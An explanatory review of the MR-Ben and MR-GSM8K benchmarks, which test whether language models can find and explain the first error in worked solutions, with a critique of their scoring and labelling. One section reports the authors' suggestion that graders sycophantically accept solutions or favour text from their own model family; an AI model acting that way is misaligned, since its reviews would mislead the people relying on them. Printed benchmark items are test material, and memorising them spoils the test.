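# MR-Ben: a benchmark that tests whether language models can find errors in reasoning

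## From answering questions to grading answers: MR-GSM8K

MR-Ben is a benchmark, or standard test, of how well a language model can find mistakes in written reasoning. In *MR-Ben*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected 5,975 questions in subjects from physics and medicine to logic and coding, and paired each with a worked solution written by a language model. The model being tested has to decide whether the solution is right, rather than answer the question itself. If the solution is wrong, the model also has to name the first wrong step and explain the mistake. The researchers call this meta-reasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. The skill matters for using one model to check another's work.

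Most of MR-Ben's design comes from *MR-GSM8K*, an earlier benchmark by some of the same people that covered only grade-school arithmetic. The first version of *MR-GSM8K* appeared in December 2023. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) presented the final version at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and included newer models among those tested.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Since 2022, language models given a multi-step problem have usually been asked to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Most benchmarks ignore the chain of thought and compare only the final answer with an answer key, which is called outcome-based evaluation. Process-based evaluation scores the steps that led to the answer. It takes far more work because somebody has to read and label the steps, whereas a program can check a final answer.

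A solution can reach the right final answer through wrong steps. In one MR-GSM8K problem, a buyer hands over $4,000 for five phones at $700 each, and the task is to find the change due. One solution correctly calculates that the phones cost $3,500, but then reverses the subtraction and wrongly states that 3,500 minus 4,000 equals 500. An outcome-based test still gives it full marks because its final answer, $500, matches the answer key.

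Zeng and colleagues saw two problems with tests of this kind, particularly GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems from 2021. Leading models already scored above 80% on GSM8K in 2023, which left little room to tell them apart. Its questions and answers had also been public for years, so they might have leaked into training data. As a warning sign, Zeng and colleagues cited a 2023 test in which some models with top GSM8K scores did unexpectedly badly on a newly released Hungarian high-school exam.

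MR-GSM8K kept the old questions but had the model grade solutions, as a teacher would, instead of answering as a student. A model that had memorised the answer key could give the change as $500, but the key would not show which line of an unfamiliar solution goes wrong. This protection is partial. MR-GSM8K concedes that developers could train for the grading task too, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it.

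### Building the test

The benchmark has three types of question. Some are unchanged GSM8K problems. Others add a request to solve the problem by writing a program. The reversed type hides one of the numbers, gives the original answer and asks for the hidden number. For example, if the phone buyer hands over X dollars and gets $500 back, what is X?

MetaMath-7B, a small model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, generated all the solutions. The researchers sampled from it with some randomness and aimed for about half of its final answers to be right. A solution was automatically marked wrong if its final answer did not match the answer key. If the answer matched, human annotators read the whole solution to check whether the reasoning was valid. In each wrong solution, they marked the first error step, which is the earliest step after which the solution can no longer reach the right answer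 by valid reasoning, and described the error. They did not count redundant steps as errors.

Two annotators labelled every item, and a supervisor settled their disagreements. Half of the items went through a second check, and the authors inspected about a tenth themselves. The final dataset has 2,999 question-solution pairs, with 1,428 correct solutions and 1,571 incorrect ones. Of these pairs, 1,418 use original questions, 1,359 use reversed ones, and only 222 ask for code. Solutions average about eight steps, with the first error around the fourth.

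Each model gets an MR-Score, which combines how well it judges solutions, locates first errors and explains them. A program can check the first two against the human labels. Explanations can be worded in too many ways for that, so GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each one matched the human explanation. Across 1,668 explanations, it agreed with human experts 82% of the time, but it was lenient, accepting 92% of the explanations the experts accepted and rejecting only 65% of those they rejected. (The 92% agreement on Zeng's conference slides for *MR-GSM8K* matches the rate for explanations the experts accepted, not the overall rate.) This leniency had little effect on total scores, because explanations count only when the tested model has already found the right step. GPT-4 scored 51.2 with the automatic judge and 49.5 with human graders.

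GPT-4 graded all three variants of the phone problem. It accepted the plain solution, which subtracts in the wrong order. It rejected the code solution because it said change cannot be negative, but the program correctly subtracts the amount owed from the amount given and prints 500. It accepted the reversed solution, which arrives at X = 4,000.

Other sample replies contain similar mistakes. GPT-4-Turbo rejected a solution for writing 112 − 3x = 85, saying the equation should have been 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged. It also accepted a solution that calculated 11/8 of $72 as $90 instead of $99. Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet found the faulty step in a problem about party gift bags, where the solution had added a fraction of the guests to a number of bags. But its proposed correction subtracted that fraction from the number of guests, which mixes up the units again. This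 last case is a decent argument for scoring explanations separately, because the model earned credit for finding the right step even though it did not understand the error.

### The scores, and what a zero means

The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores don't show how well current models perform. All figures come from prompts without worked examples. They are percentages except for the MR-Score, which is given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

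| Model | Correct solutions passed | Wrong solutions flagged | First errors located | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89.3 | 96.8 | 68.3 | 70.7 |
| o1-mini | 93.3 | 95.6 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 48.8 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 38.9 | 38.3 |
| Deepseek-v2-236B | 60.1 | 87.2 | 26.8 | 29.8 |
| Phi3-3.8B | 11.3 | 98.5 | 32.9 | 22.9 |
| MAmmoTH-70B | 88.0 | 23.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
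| WizardMath-7B | 99.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| MetaMath-70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The scores are spread much more widely than on GSM8K itself, as the authors wanted. Larger models did not always score higher, and Llama3-70B beat a model more than three times its size. The authors were also impressed that Phi3-3.8B, a very small model, slightly outscored the 72-billion-parameter Qwen1.5. That result deserves some suspicion because Phi3 rejected nearly nine in ten of the correct solutions. Two of the three parts of the MR-Score count only the wrong solutions, so a model that rejects almost everything gets far more chances to locate errors than one that approves almost everything.

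The bottom three rows are models that their developers had tuned for mathematics. Zeng and colleagues took their low scores as a sign that such tuning produces a superficial grasp of mathematics. But a model can also score zero because it never gives a verdict in the required form, and this clearly explains much of MetaMath-70B's result. It passed 7.8% of the correct solutions and flagged 0.3% of the wrong ones. A model that gave a verdict every time would have to be wrong almost every time to get these figures. Much more likely, MetaMath-70B mostly gave no usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues report that it could not follow the grading instructions and seemed overfitted to the GSM8K answer format. WizardMath-7B scored near zero because it approved almost everything.

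A model can score far below its ability when its answers aren't in the expected format. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) compared ways of marking the same answers to 100 easy science questions. Human readers marked 93 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correct, while a standard program that looked for answers in a fixed pattern marked 3 correct.

The figure of exactly zero is also slightly uncertain. In an appendix comparing human and automatic graders, Zeng and colleagues report that MetaMath-70B located 22 of 1,573 first errors and had an MR-Score of 1.3, which is still close to zero.

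Still, a training experiment suggests that format may not explain everything. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 plant errors at random steps in correct GSM8K solutions. They then trained Llama-2-70B on the GSM8K training set together with about 5,000 of these incorrect solutions and 4,000 correct ones, all with written assessments. Although the model had been trained on thousands of examples in the grading format, it reached an MR-Score of only 10.5, located 21% of first errors and explained 6% of them correctly. It also tended to reject solutions, and accepted only 32% of the correct ones. Llama 2 was not a strong model, so the experiment doesn't show the most that training could achieve. It does suggest that a maths-tuned model of that generation would have stayed near the bottom even with perfect formatting. Nobody can tell from the published totals how much of any one model's zero comes from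 format.

### Examples that tilt the verdict

The researchers also ran every model with three worked examples in the prompt, hoping to help those that struggled with the instructions. The maths-tuned models mostly went back to solving the problems instead of grading the answers. The effect on the general chat models' total scores was mixed. GPT-4-Turbo rose from 50.5 to 53.0, and Claude 3 Haiku fell from 15.3 to 4.9.

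With the examples, most models outside the o1 family became more likely to judge a solution correct. Haiku went from passing 70% of correct solutions and flagging 52% of wrong ones to passing 99% and flagging 8%. Two of the three examples showed correct solutions, and the authors suspected that the models were picking up this proportion. They tested this by reducing the number of correct examples from two to one to none. Only Llama3-70B's verdicts shifted in the expected direction, while those of the two smaller models tested, Phi3-3.8B and Llama3-8B, shifted the opposite way. The choice of examples therefore affects the verdict, but simple copying of the proportion does not explain why. This is a serious fault in a grader, since the examples contain no information about whether the next solution is right.

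### Slow thinking and o1

Zeng and colleagues call the missing ability "System-2" thinking, a term the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised for slow, deliberate thought. They use it to mean carefully checking a solution's assumptions, conditions, calculations and logic to find where it fails. They blame its absence on training that rewards only correct solutions. A model trained this way, they argue, learns to imitate good solutions without learning what separates them from bad ones.

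The ICLR version added OpenAI's o1 models, which write a long chain of thought, with checking and backtracking, before they reply. They scored 70.7 and 69.2, about 20 points above GPT-4-Turbo. MR-Ben presents this as support for its hypothesis, and the result does fit. The prompt told every model to examine the solution step by step before giving a verdict, so that instruction alone can't explain o1's advantage. But o1 differed from the other models in its training and probably in much else, and no experiment in the paper varies deliberation while holding the rest fixed. "System-2" is better taken as a description of the behaviour the test demands than as an established explanation of why some models manage it. The o1 models did not master the task either, since o1-preview flagged 97% of the wrong solutions but found the first error in only 68% of them.

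Open models soon caught up with GPT-4-Turbo. Srivastava and colleagues measured 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, 40.6 for Llama-3.1-70B and 24.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The first two scored almost the same on GSM8K, 95.4% and 95.1%, so the grading task still separated models that GSM8K could not. Their paper presents Qwen's 55.6 as a win over GPT-4-Turbo's 53.0, but the 53.0 comes from the run with three examples, and the comparable figure is 50.5. Small gaps mean little here anyway, since a compressed copy of Llama-3.1-70B scored 44.2, higher than the full model.

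The same paper is too quick to rule out leakage. It argues that the benchmark appeared after June 2024, but the first version had been public since December 2023.

### Why arithmetic was too narrow

Other groups had already labelled reasoning step by step. PRM800K marks each step of solutions to MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, as positive, neutral or negative, but does not record why a step is wrong. MR-GSM8K borrowed its labelling scheme for finding the first error. BIG-Bench Mistake has 2,186 items from five symbolic and logical reasoning tasks, and tests whether models can locate the error. MR-Math includes reasons for the errors, as MR-GSM8K does, but has only 459 questions, also from MATH.

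In the MR-Ben paper, Zeng and colleagues criticized the scope and size of all these sets, including their own. A model that can spot a backwards subtraction may miss a false assumption in a chemistry solution, and grade-school problems require almost no specialist knowledge. The MR-GSM8K paper had acknowledged another weakness. Every solution came from MetaMath-7B, so the test covered only the kinds of errors one small model makes, and other models or people may make different ones. For MR-Ben, Zeng and colleagues took questions from high-school to professional level and had three models write the solutions.

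## How MR-Ben was built and how it is scored

### Questions and solutions

MR-Ben reuses questions from three older tests. Zeng and colleagues sampled questions on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and medicine from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. The logic questions come from LogiQA, which is also multiple choice, and the coding problems come from MHPP, where each solution is a short Python function.

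GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2 and Mistral-Medium wrote the solutions, in the versions available in February 2024. The researchers wanted varied solutions with fairly subtle mistakes, so they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1. Solutions had to come in numbered steps, except in coding, where each line of the program counts as a step. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers also prompted the models to examine the options one by one before choosing.

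Zeng and colleagues explain in the dataset's notes that each question has three solutions, one from each model. The 5,975 items are therefore pairs of a question and a solution, with only about 2,000 different questions among them. A grader that doesn't know a relevant chemistry fact may well misjudge all three solutions to a question, so the benchmark provides less independent evidence than its size suggests.

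### A worked example

One chemistry question concerns gases leaking through a pinhole. Helium leaks 5.33 times faster than an unknown gas, which could be carbon dioxide, methane, pentane (C5H12) or octane (C8H18). By Graham's law, a gas leaks at a rate inversely proportional to the square root of its molar mass. Helium has a molar mass of 4, so the molar mass M of the unknown gas follows from:

√(M / 4) = 5.33, so M = 4 × 5.33² ≈ 114

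Octane has a molar mass of 114, so octane is the answer.

The solution to be graded starts correctly. Step 1 states Graham's law, step 2 sets out to find the molar masses, and step 3 lists them, with 44 for carbon dioxide. Step 4 wrongly inverts the ratio, using √(4/44) for carbon dioxide instead of √(44/4). The final answer is carbon dioxide.

A model grading this solution has to comment on each step, then answer "incorrect", identify step 4 as the error and explain it, ideally with a correction. The human explanation is that the unknown gas should be over helium in the ratio. If a solution is correct, the model writes "N/A" for the error step and the explanation.

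Step 4 also contains an arithmetic error that the human explanation leaves out. The square root of 4/44 is about 0.302, but the solution gives 0.316. A grader that found only this error would get credit for identifying the right step, but its explanation would not match the human one. That seems fair, since fixing the arithmetic would still leave the ratio inverted.

### How people labelled the solutions

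An annotation company recruited annotators with at least a bachelor's degree and chose them by their performance on a small trial set. They labelled solutions in the same way as for *MR-GSM8K* and also rewrote the first wrong step. They could consult textbooks and search engines but not language models.

Two annotators again labelled each item, and 14 quality controllers settled disagreements. This time other annotators reviewed every item instead of half, partly to keep labels consistent across different solutions to the same question. Four senior checkers then inspected a random 10% of the items. Zeng and colleagues do not report how often the first two annotators agreed, which would have helped show how clear-cut the errors are.

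The labelling rules also conflict. The paper defines the first error step as the one that makes the right answer unreachable, but maths and physics annotators had instructions to count any obvious error, "regardless of whether this error affects the final calculation result".

The annotators followed the stricter instructions in one maths example. The task was to find the smallest number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 or by 3, and a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. In step 2, Claude 2 wrongly wrote that 43 divided by 4 leaves 1, when it leaves 3. It rejected 43 anyway because of the remainder when divided by 5, and then chose 37. The annotators marked the solution as incorrect from step 2, even though the final answer was right.

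Asking the models to go through every option probably produced more of these harmless errors. A grader that noticed such an error and dismissed it as harmless would lose marks, even though the paper's definition supports that judgment. But GPT-4-Turbo didn't notice the error here, as it wrote that it had checked the remainders for 43 and found them correct.

### Mistakes in the answer keys and labels

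The older tests contain some wrong answers, so the annotators could replace an answer key with their own. The dataset stores the original and the modified answer, and the labels follow the modified one. (The coding problems have no such field.)

In a chemistry question about the magnetic moment of a carbon-13 nucleus, the annotators changed the answer from 9.1445 × 10⁻²⁷ to 6.1445 × 10⁻²⁷ joules per tesla. The standard formula for the size of the moment gives the new value.

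One of the annotators' changes to the medical answers looks wrong. A patient's blood pressure falls after surgeons remove the left side of her colon, including a tumour at the bend near the spleen, and the question asks which structure they probably damaged. The original answer was the spleen, but the annotators changed it to the middle colic artery. Injury to the spleen is a well-known complication of this operation, so the original answer was probably right.

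Some of the human explanations are faulty too. For the carbon-13 question, the dataset has two versions of the correct formula, and one leaves out a square root. In a maths problem comparing two loans, the answer key correctly gives a difference of $382, but the human correction picks the $383 option.

In both of the paper's coding examples, the line the annotators marked comes just after the faulty one. One program checks whether pairs of animals stand side by side, but wrongly requires each pair to be in a fixed place. The annotators marked the line after that condition, while GPT-4-Turbo named the condition itself and still got credit for the right step. Scoring therefore seems to allow some leeway in matching lines, at least in coding.

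All these cases come from 14 examples that the researchers chose for their appendix, so they don't establish an error rate for the whole dataset. But they show that a grader can occasionally lose marks for a correct judgment.

### The seven subjects

| Subject | Source | Pairs | Correct solutions | Average steps | Average first error step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MMLU | 918 | 16.2% | 6.8 | 3.1 |
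| Medicine | MMLU | 828 | 31.0% | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Biology | MMLU | 1,035 | 59.6% | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Physics | MMLU | 667 | 47.8% | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Chemistry | MMLU | 848 | 45.0% | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| Logic | LogiQA | 1,441 | 51.1% | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Coding | MHPP | 238 | 31.1% | 32.5 (lines) | 14.0 (line) |

Zeng and colleagues report that 40.3% of all solutions are correct and that solutions average 9.5 steps. Both figures are averages across the seven subjects, not weighted by the number of solutions in each. If every solution counts equally, about 42% are correct. The 9.5 is misleading because it mixes lines of code with steps of reasoning. Outside coding, a typical solution has five or six steps, and the first error comes around the third.

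Mathematics stands out because 84% of its solutions are wrong, leaving only about 149 correct ones. The researchers suggest that the problems may be complex or ambiguous. Longer solutions are somewhat more likely to be wrong in coding, chemistry and mathematics, but the correlations are weak (at most 0.2 in absolute value).

Each model's overall score is also an unweighted average of its scores in the seven subjects. Coding therefore counts as much as logic, which has six times as many pairs. GPT-4-Turbo's best subject was coding and its worst was logic, and its published average of 43.2 would drop to about 41.3 if subjects were weighted by their number of pairs.

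### From verdicts to the MR-Score

The MR-Score comes from *MR-GSM8K* and has three parts. The first measures the verdicts with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Call a correct solution that the grader accepts a true positive (TP) and a wrong one that it rejects a true negative (TN). A wrong solution that it accepts is a false positive (FP), and a correct one that it rejects is a false negative (FN). Then:

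MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

The result runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to +1, when every verdict is right. Suppose 40 of 100 solutions are correct, and a grader accepts 30 of those and rejects 45 of the 60 wrong ones. Its MCC is (30 × 45 − 15 × 10) / √(45 × 40 × 60 × 55), or about 0.49.

Zeng and colleagues chose MCC over plain accuracy because they had seen many models accept or reject nearly every solution, which accuracy can reward. A grader that rejected every maths solution in MR-Ben would be right 84% of the time but would get an MCC of 0.

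The other two parts use only the wrong solutions:

Step accuracy = wrong solutions whose first error the grader located / all wrong solutions

Reason accuracy = wrong solutions whose first error the grader located and explained correctly / all wrong solutions

The MR-Score is a weighted sum of the three parts, with any negative MCC counted as 0. Neither paper gives the weights, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce most of the published scores:

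MR-Score = 0.2 × max(0, MCC) + 0.3 × step accuracy + 0.5 × reason accuracy

In biology, GPT-4-Turbo had an MCC of 63.33 (after multiplying by 100), a step accuracy of 41.77 and a reason accuracy of 39.14. The formula gives 12.67 + 12.53 + 19.57, or 44.8, but the published score is 44.7.

Zeng and colleagues published the separate parts of the score for 12 models. For tests with no worked examples in the prompt, these weights reproduce nine models' scores in every subject to within about 0.2 points. The exceptions are GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral-Large and Claude 3 Haiku. For GPT-4-Turbo, the formula gives 41.7 in chemistry and 31.0 in logic, but the published scores are 44.0 and 34.1. Perhaps the two sets of figures come from different runs. Haiku's published coding score of 9.0 should be about 0.9. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point, and it raises Haiku's overall average from 3.2 to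 4.4.

### Are the weights reasonable?

The researchers looked for the weights that would separate the models' scores the most. Several sets did this about equally well, and the researchers chose the one that gave the most weight to explaining the error, the hardest task. They argue that small changes to the weights make little difference, because the models rank in much the same order on all three parts.

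The paper's figures only partly support this. Deepseek-Coder-7B has the lowest average MCC of the 12 models but the fourth-highest step accuracy, at 20%. Guessing could explain much of that accuracy. A grader that rejected every solution and picked a step at random would find roughly 18% of the first errors outside coding, where solutions average 5.6 steps. In coding, where solutions are much longer, Deepseek-Coder-7B found only 4%.

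Random guessing raises step accuracy but not MCC. By these figures, the random guesser would have an MR-Score of about 5 without explaining any errors, slightly more than GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4.0. Low scores on MR-Ben are therefore weak evidence of which model is better.

The weights can also decide close comparisons. Phi3-3.8B beats Qwen1.5-72B by 11.9 to 11.5, but would narrowly lose if all three parts counted equally. Choosing weights to separate models is reasonable for a ranking, but the resulting score doesn't measure how useful a grader would be in practice, where wrongly rejecting good work might do more harm than failing to explain an error.

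### How reliable is the judge model?

As in *MR-GSM8K*, GPT-4-Turbo judges the explanations by comparing them with the human ones. The researchers assumed this comparison would be much easier than finding the error. They also wanted to save labour, since some coding and chemistry explanations each took them more than ten minutes to check.

To test the judge, Zeng and colleagues checked 100 of its decisions and agreed with 92. They agreed on all 33 cases in biology and medicine but on only 10 of 13 in mathematics. The sample included only eight coding cases. With 100 cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 85% and 96%. Agreement was 82% in the larger test in *MR-GSM8K*, which used an earlier version of GPT-4-Turbo.

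The 92% agreement with people is also less impressive because the judge accepts most explanations. In a separate test it accepted 86% of 1,436 explanations, so a judge that accepted everything might agree with people nearly as often. The researchers do not say whether the judge was too lenient or too strict in the eight disagreements.

That separate test compared GPT-4-Turbo with two other judges, Qwen2-72B and a DeepSeek coding model. Zeng and colleagues considered the results consistent and estimated that the choice of judge would change the total MR-Score by less than 1%. The three judges accepted similar numbers of explanations in most subjects, but in coding GPT-4-Turbo accepted 83 of 138, the DeepSeek model 100 and Qwen2-72B 99. For a model that located half of the coding errors, a difference that large would change its coding score by about three points and its overall average by less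 than half a point. The published totals don't show whether the judges accepted the same explanations.

GPT-4-Turbo is also one of the models being tested, so it judges its own explanations. It accepted about 91% of them, compared with about 76% of those from DeepSeek-V2, though its explanations may have been better. The human grades in *MR-GSM8K* offer a partial check. Grading with GPT-4-Turbo instead of people raised GPT-4's score by 1.7 points and Claude 2's by 1.2, so any favouritism towards its own family made little difference there. The researchers did not publish the same comparison for MR-Ben.

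## What models scored and what the follow-up experiments showed

### The 2024 scores

The table gives average MR-Scores from the tests that Zeng and colleagues ran in 2024, using prompts without worked examples.

| Model | Developer | Average MR-Score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 58.9 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 51.0 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 45.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | OpenAI | 43.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 35.3 |
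| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 33.5 |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-V2-236B | DeepSeek | 30.2 |
| Mistral-Large | Mistral | 21.3 |
| Llama3-70B | Meta | 19.2 |
| Phi3-3.8B | Microsoft | 11.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | OpenAI | 4.0 |

All of these models are old now. There seem to be no published MR-Scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026, which would probably do much better. Scores were already rising fast in 2024, when Meta's next 70B model, Llama 3.1, reached 30.9.

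The averages hide large differences between subjects. In mathematics, o1-mini scored 68.5, far above GPT-4-Turbo's 44.3. In logic, the hardest subject for most models, o1-mini scored only 30.7, below GPT-4-Turbo's 34.1. Weighting subjects equally also raises the averages of models that are good at coding, which has the fewest items. Llama3-70B scored 29.8 in coding and no more than 20.4 in any other subject. Without coding, its lead over the similarly sized DeepSeek-67B would shrink from 4.0 points to 2.1.

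Zeng and colleagues published two sets of scores for the Llama 3 models when prompted without worked examples, and do not explain why they differ. Llama3-70B averages 19.2 in one set and 17.7 in the other. Llama3-8B's averages are close (12.2 and 11.7), but its coding score is 15.8 in one set and 9.1 in the other. A gap of a point or two between models therefore means little, and even a larger gap in a single subject may be due to chance.

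### Telling the model that the solution is wrong

A model may miss an error because it doesn't look for one, or because it looks and can't find it. One experiment helps separate these causes by comparing how four models graded 100 wrong solutions from each subject, with and without a hint in the prompt that the solution was incorrect.

| Model | First errors located, no hint | With hint | Errors explained, no hint | With hint |
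|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 40.9% | 41.6% | 37.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.5% | 34.6% | 9.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 15.5% | 26.4% | 6.6% | 11.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Llama3-70B located more than twice as many errors with the hint that a solution contained one. Some of the gain could be luck, because a model that knows there is an error may guess the right step. But it also explained almost three times as many errors, which is hard to do by guessing, so it could evidently find many errors that it normally missed.

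GPT-4-Turbo hardly improved when it was told that a solution was wrong. It still failed to locate the first error 58% of the time, so failing to detect that a solution was wrong was not its main problem.

Nobody could give such a hint in practice, because the grader's job is to find out whether the solution is wrong. The experiment also included no correct solutions, so it can't show how many the models would have rejected after a false hint.

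### Missed errors and false alarms

Zeng and colleagues also read 42 of GPT-4's gradings from all seven subjects. GPT-4 failed in 21 of them, each time by accepting a wrong solution.

The MR-Ben paper suggests two reasons. Models trained to follow instructions may tend to go along with whatever is in the prompt, including the solution they are supposed to check. Models may also favour text written by themselves or by closely related models, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a third of the solutions.

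The hint experiment counts against both explanations. Telling GPT-4 that a solution was wrong helped it less than it helped Llama3-70B. If GPT-4 had detected errors but not reported them because of sycophancy or bias, the hint should have helped it just as much. More likely, it usually failed to detect the error.

GPT-4 doesn't always lean towards accepting solutions. On *MR-GSM8K*, GPT-4-Turbo raised more than three false alarms for every error it missed. Those were grade-school problems, while MR-Ben's questions require far more knowledge, and a grader that doesn't know the relevant chemistry may miss the error. Favouritism towards GPT-written solutions could still explain part of the difference, since no GPT model wrote the *MR-GSM8K* solutions. Comparing how often GPT-4 misses errors in GPT-3.5-Turbo's solutions and in Claude 2's would help test this.

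### Newer results from process reward models

The most recent MR-Ben results come from Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*. They tested process reward models, which are trained to score each step of a solution. Developers use them to train other models or to choose among several solutions. These models output only numbers, so they can't explain errors, and Pisano and Navigli replaced the MR-Score with a measure called F1:

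F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C)

E is the percentage of wrong solutions in which the model locates the first error, and C is the percentage of correct solutions it accepts. F1 is low if either is low. Pisano and Navigli also left out coding, so their figures are not comparable with the 2024 scores.

The best model that Pisano and Navigli tested averaged 37.2. All the models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and most scored far higher in mathematics than in other subjects. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which they call the strongest existing model of its kind at that size, scored 55.5 in mathematics, 22.8 in biology and 19.0 in logic. In biology it accepted 86% of the correct solutions but found the first error in only 13% of the wrong ones.

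Pisano and Navigli generated training data from planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. A program finds the shortest plan and scores each possible move, from 0 for an impossible move to 1 for an optimal one, so no human has to label anything. They added this data to an existing set of labelled maths solutions and used both to train a model based on Llama-3.1-8B. Its average score rose from 28.1 to 37.2, and its biology score rose from 25.0 to 36.6 even though the puzzles contain no biology. Pisano and Navigli think the puzzles may teach a model to check whether the conditions for each step hold.

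Some of the improvement may just come from flagging more solutions as wrong. After further training on the puzzles, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located 18% of the first errors in biology, up from 13%, but accepted only 76% of the correct solutions, down from 86%. F1 still rose from 22.8 to 29.6, because it depends mostly on the lower of the two percentages. Whether this makes the model a better grader depends on how harmful it is to reject a correct solution.

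General language models may instead tend to report errors that aren't there. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *LSR-Ben*, a separate test on science and logic, that these models were more prone to this than process reward models, which overlooked more errors. GPT-4's 21 missed errors are therefore poor evidence about language models in general.

### Asking for a second look

In another experiment, Zeng and colleagues asked models to grade a solution, review their grading, and then give a final version of it. The prompts didn't indicate whether the first grading was right. Earlier researchers had found that models usually can't correct their own reasoning without such feedback.

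Llama3-70B's score rose from 17.7 to 27.5, GPT-4-Turbo's rose from 43.2 to 45.5, and Llama3-8B's fell from 11.7 to 11.3. GPT-4-Turbo's gain could be noise, since it is not much larger than the 1.5-point difference between Llama3-70B's two sets of scores, but Llama3-70B's gain is too large to be noise.

GPT-4-Turbo rarely changed its answers, while Llama3-70B changed many, some from wrong to correct and others from correct to wrong. Llama3-70B's score rose mainly because it corrected many of its answers about where the first error was. The researchers saw this as inconsistency that happened to raise the score, not as a sign of better reasoning, and concluded that language models generally can't refine their own work effectively.

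The hint experiment suggests a more specific explanation, though nobody has tested it. Asking Llama3-70B to check its grading may have made it more likely to reject any solution, wrong or correct. Its verdicts might then have improved little overall, but it would have located more errors, since only wrong solutions count for that. This matches the pattern the researchers describe. It would also raise the MR-Score, because locating and explaining errors in wrong solutions makes up four-fifths of the weight.

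### Worked examples and written analysis

Adding worked examples to the prompt did little for the stronger models. With zero, one, two and three examples, GPT-4-Turbo scored 43.2, 44.7, 44.1 and 44.5, and Llama3-70B scored 17.7, 20.4, 19.8 and 19.3. Llama3-8B's score fell steadily from 11.7 to 7.3. The researchers suspect that long examples distract models from the task, and they recommend using one example, although Llama3-8B did best with none.

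Although the averages changed little, some scores in individual subjects changed a lot. Adding one example to the prompt raised Llama3-70B's biology score from 19.9 to 30.5 but cut its coding score from 28.2 to 15.3. As with *MR-GSM8K*, a model's score depends partly on how the tester writes the prompt.

The written analysis mattered much more. When the researchers had models give their verdicts immediately, without first commenting on each step, scores fell to nearly zero, even for models as large as Llama3-70B. They don't give exact figures.

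This is probably the paper's best evidence that deliberation helps, because the model and the task stayed the same and only the written analysis was removed. But a score near zero is lower than a lack of deliberation alone should produce, since marking every solution wrong and guessing the step would score about 5. The models must have accepted almost every solution or failed to answer in the required format, and neither is quite the same as reasoning badly.

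### Does o1's lead show System-2 thinking?

The first version of the paper, from June 2024, called MR-Ben a "comprehensive meta-reasoning benchmark" and had no results for o1. The October 2024 revision added the o1 models, and its new title described the benchmark as evaluating System-2 thinking. The questions and scoring stayed the same. Since the new description and the o1 scores appeared together, o1's lead can't count as confirming an earlier prediction.

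The effect of removing the written analysis makes it plausible that o1's long reasoning helped, but the logic results don't fit this explanation well. Logic questions need little specialist knowledge and a lot of careful inference, so long reasoning should help there if it helps anywhere. Yet o1-mini scored lower than GPT-4-Turbo in logic and 24 points higher in mathematics. A simpler explanation for its uneven scores is that o1-mini grades best in the subjects where it is best at solving problems. OpenAI had promoted it as especially strong in mathematics and coding.

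### Is grading a separate skill from solving?

Zeng and colleagues argue that many models can answer questions correctly but struggle to find errors in reasoning. They compare models' scores on MR-Ben with their scores on MMLU, which supplied most of MR-Ben's questions. GPT-4-Turbo scored 86.4% on MMLU and 43.2 on MR-Ben, while Mistral-Large scored 81.2% on MMLU and 21.3 on MR-Ben.

The drop in scores from MMLU to MR-Ben proves little because the two benchmarks' scales are so different. Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions but far less on MR-Ben. The ranking of the models is better evidence. DeepSeek-V2 scored 78.5% on MMLU, below Mistral-Large, but 30.2 on MR-Ben, above Mistral-Large. However, this is only one pair of models, and MMLU also covers subjects such as law and history that MR-Ben leaves out.

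Being able to solve a problem must help a model judge whether a solution is correct, because it can reject any solution with a different final answer without reading the steps. It can go wrong only on solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

The coding results suggest that locating an error takes more than recognising that a solution is wrong. Deepseek-Coder-33B, a model trained mainly on code, scored only 8.4 in coding, below the much smaller Phi3-3.8B at 9.1. The researchers conclude that specialised training doesn't guarantee better reasoning even in its own field. But Deepseek-Coder was better than Phi3 at judging whether programs were correct, with an MCC of 26 against 14 (after multiplying by 100), and its own MCC never exceeded 12 in any other subject. Its coding score was low because it located the first wrong line in only 5% of the faulty programs. Its training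 may well have helped it to recognise bad code without helping it to say where the code went wrong.

GPT-4-Turbo's results with the hint support the same conclusion. It could presumably answer many of these questions, yet it located only 42% of the errors when told they were there. Some of the misses may be due to the labels, since the annotation rules conflict over which errors count. A cleaner test would have each model solve the MR-Ben questions first, then measure how well it grades solutions to the questions it answered correctly.

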